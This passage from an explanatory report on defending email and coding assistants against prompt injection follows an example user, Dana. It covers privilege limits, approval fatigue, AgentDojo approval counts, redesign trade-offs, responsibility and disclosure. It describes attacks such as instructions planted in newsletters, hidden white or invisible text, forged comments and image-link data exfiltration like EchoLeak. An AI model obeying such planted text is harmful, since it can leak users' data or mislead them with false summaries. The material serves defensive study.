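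David C recommends a stricter principle, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. After reading the furniture firm's newsletter, Dana's assistant could do only what the firm could do, which is send Dana an email. The rule is easy to understand and would prevent most serious harm. But it would also stop the assistant from reading the venue's quote and then writing to Priya from Dana's account, unless a design like CaMeL kept the two tasks separate.

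### What people can usefully approve

All these designs eventually block something the user wants, and the usual remedy is to ask the user for approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends human approval before actions that could do widespread damage. Approval works best when the action is rare and the person can check it, as with a payment to a new account. It can't protect Dana from a false summary, because the assistant takes no unusual action that she could refuse. Meta adds that asking is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

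Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. The figures below are for agents using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels and asks only when an action breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
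| Prudentia, which also tells the model what the rules are | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's own design, can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten separate actions. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia required 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

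Endorsement saves time but lets the attacker do more if the user makes a mistake. Dana might see nine sensible jobs in the formatted email while the model also reads a tenth in white text, so the approval screen should show her the exact text the model will receive.

For a single action, Dana needs to see the recipient's full address, the complete message and any attachments. She also needs to know where the important details came from, for example that the account number came from an email from someone outside the firm. Ordinary software should produce this information from its records, because a model's explanation can repeat an attacker's forgery, as it did in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents. Even a complete display has limits, because a careful user could miss data hidden in a draft with invisible characters, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. They add that reviewing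 drafts by voice would be much harder than at a desk.

People may also stop reading the requests. If Dana is asked to approve 20 actions a day and one in 5,000 is malicious, she would see one malicious request about every working year, on average. Costa and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues, and Tallam and Miller all warn about this fatigue, but they rely on earlier research about security prompts and did not test anyone. In their experiment, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. They show how to ask less often, which should help, but they don't measure how many attacks a tired person would catch.

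### Dana's assistant, redesigned

The assistant could keep its three tools under a design that combines several of these ideas. A privileged model writes the plan from Dana's request. Ordinary software selects emails by the sender address that the mail server recorded, then gives them to a quarantined model one at a time. When Dana asks for the venue's quote, the newsletter never reaches a model, so a forged "email from the venue" in its text has no effect. The software labels every value, including saved notes. It also displays answers as plain text without images or outside links, which blocks the kind of channel EchoLeak used to send data out.

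| Dana's request | What happens | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the venue's quote with the budget and tell Priya | Runs without confirmation | The venue's account has been hacked, or its figure is wrong |
| Summarise this morning's mail | Runs without confirmation | Planted text makes the summary false |
| Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week | Dana confirms the list of names | A stranger who writes often gets onto the list |
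| Send the attendee list to the address in the caterer's email | Dana confirms the address and attachment | She approves a look-alike address |
| Reply to this email with the information the sender wants | Dana approves the full draft | She misses a private detail in it |
| Do what this support ticket asks | Lost as a single instruction, but Dana can endorse the ticket or approve each step | She endorses a harmful line among honest ones |
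| Deal with my inbox while I'm on holiday | Lost, but the assistant can prepare drafts for her return | A draft contains something false |

Dana can still do most of what she does in a normal week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about email and calendar assistants, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But Dana can no longer ask the assistant to use its own judgement while she does something else. Such requests are among the most attractive uses of an agent, so a company that adopts this design loses part of the reason for buying an agent.

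### Three views on deployment

Some people expect better models to make the risk tolerable. Test results from 2026 make this a reasonable view, since the best models now resist most attacks that worked a year or two earlier. A firm also doesn't need a perfect model, since it already manages the losses when employees fall for phishing. Meta's rule allows for such progress, because it applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Meta is also working on oversight agents that could handle some of the approvals people now give.

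The comparison with employees is imperfect because thousands of assistants may run on one model and make the same mistake for the same reason, which two employees rarely do. An attacker can also test emails on a copy of the model until one works.

Others believe that only the design of the whole system can provide assurance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Costa and colleagues argue that banks, hospitals and large companies need protection that doesn't depend on how a model responds. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past 12 other defences of this general kind about as easily.

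Companies that train models accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells businesses that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. Security teams therefore have to check who the agent is acting for and keep its work within set limits.

A more cautious view is that companies should not yet deploy assistants with some combinations of access. This follows from David C's advice not to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He expects no product to eliminate that risk, and warns against any vendor that claims to stop prompt injection completely. Meta takes a similar position on unsupervised agents with all three of the properties it lists, and so does Willison on systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

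System design helps most with actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, because a fixed rule can prevent the worst outcomes without relying on a model's judgement. It does much less to prevent false summaries, where the main hope is better models, along with users who check important claims at the source. Caution is justified for agents that work unattended, read strangers' text and can do something irreversible, because a plan fixed in advance would defeat their purpose and nobody is there to approve changes. A firm might reasonably let the same agent tidy a calendar, because the firm can undo any damage.

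### Who is responsible

The person who planted the instruction is to blame for the harm, but the victim may never identify them. The people who could have limited the attack are responsible for preventing it.

The assistant's developer decides whether answers can load outside images, whether the model sees untrusted text before it plans, and what the product may do without asking. These defaults affect every customer. David C says SQL injection led to a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. He fears that companies will repeat the pattern by adding AI to most of their software before they design for prompt injection. If he is right, developers bear the largest share of the responsibility, because few customers can fix an unsafe design themselves.

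The company that deploys the assistant chooses which mailboxes, files and payment systems to connect, and should keep enough logs to notice an attack. David C suggests recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigating failed calls, which may be an attacker's early attempts. Checking failed calls won't catch an attacker who practises elsewhere, but the logs would still help an investigator afterwards.

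*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a healthcare technology company restricted nine agents. Each could connect only to outside services on an approved list, and a separate program held the passwords and keys so that the agents never saw them. Before these changes, the company had found 12 keys in one agent's settings file. Maiti, who works for the company, matches its controls to 11 known kinds of failure but does not report testing them by attacking the finished system.

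The company may have the same legal duties regardless of who wrote the planted text. US health privacy rules require notification within 60 days of an unauthorised disclosure of patient information. Maiti found no published regulatory guidance on securing autonomous agents in healthcare, so companies have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply.

A content platform, such as a shop that hosts reviews, can remove invisible text and show who wrote each comment, but it can't be expected to know which ordinary-looking sentence will mislead another company's assistant. In Choi and colleagues' example of a forged maintainer's comment, the website had correctly recorded the real author, so the fault was mainly in the coding agent.

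Dana has the least control. She can't see the newsletter's hidden text or inspect the assistant's policies, and asking for a summary of her mail is a normal use of the product. She shares some responsibility if she approves a bad payment after a clear warning that the account number came from a stranger, but a screen that shows only "Continue with payment?" just shifts the developer's blame to her.

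### Reporting and tracking the flaws

Researchers who find such a flaw usually report it privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. Choi and colleagues notified four developers before submitting their paper, and all but Nanobrowser had replied by the time the paper appeared.

Private reports and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities work best for a specific defect, such as the route for sending data out that Microsoft closed after EchoLeak. They work less well for the model's tendency to follow planted text, which isn't confined to one version of a program and can remain after the vendor marks the entry as fixed. Vendors and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw, as Google's and Slack's first replies showed. If an attack needs one supplier's tool to read private data and another's to send it out, each supplier can say that its own tool worked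 correctly.

Vulnerability catalogue entries traditionally list the update customers need to install. When a vendor fixes an AI service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the entry may be the only notice they get. The entry would be more useful if it described how the attacker's text reached the model, what the assistant could have done as a result, whether the fix changed the model or only blocked a route for data to leave, and what traces an attack would have left in the customer's logs.
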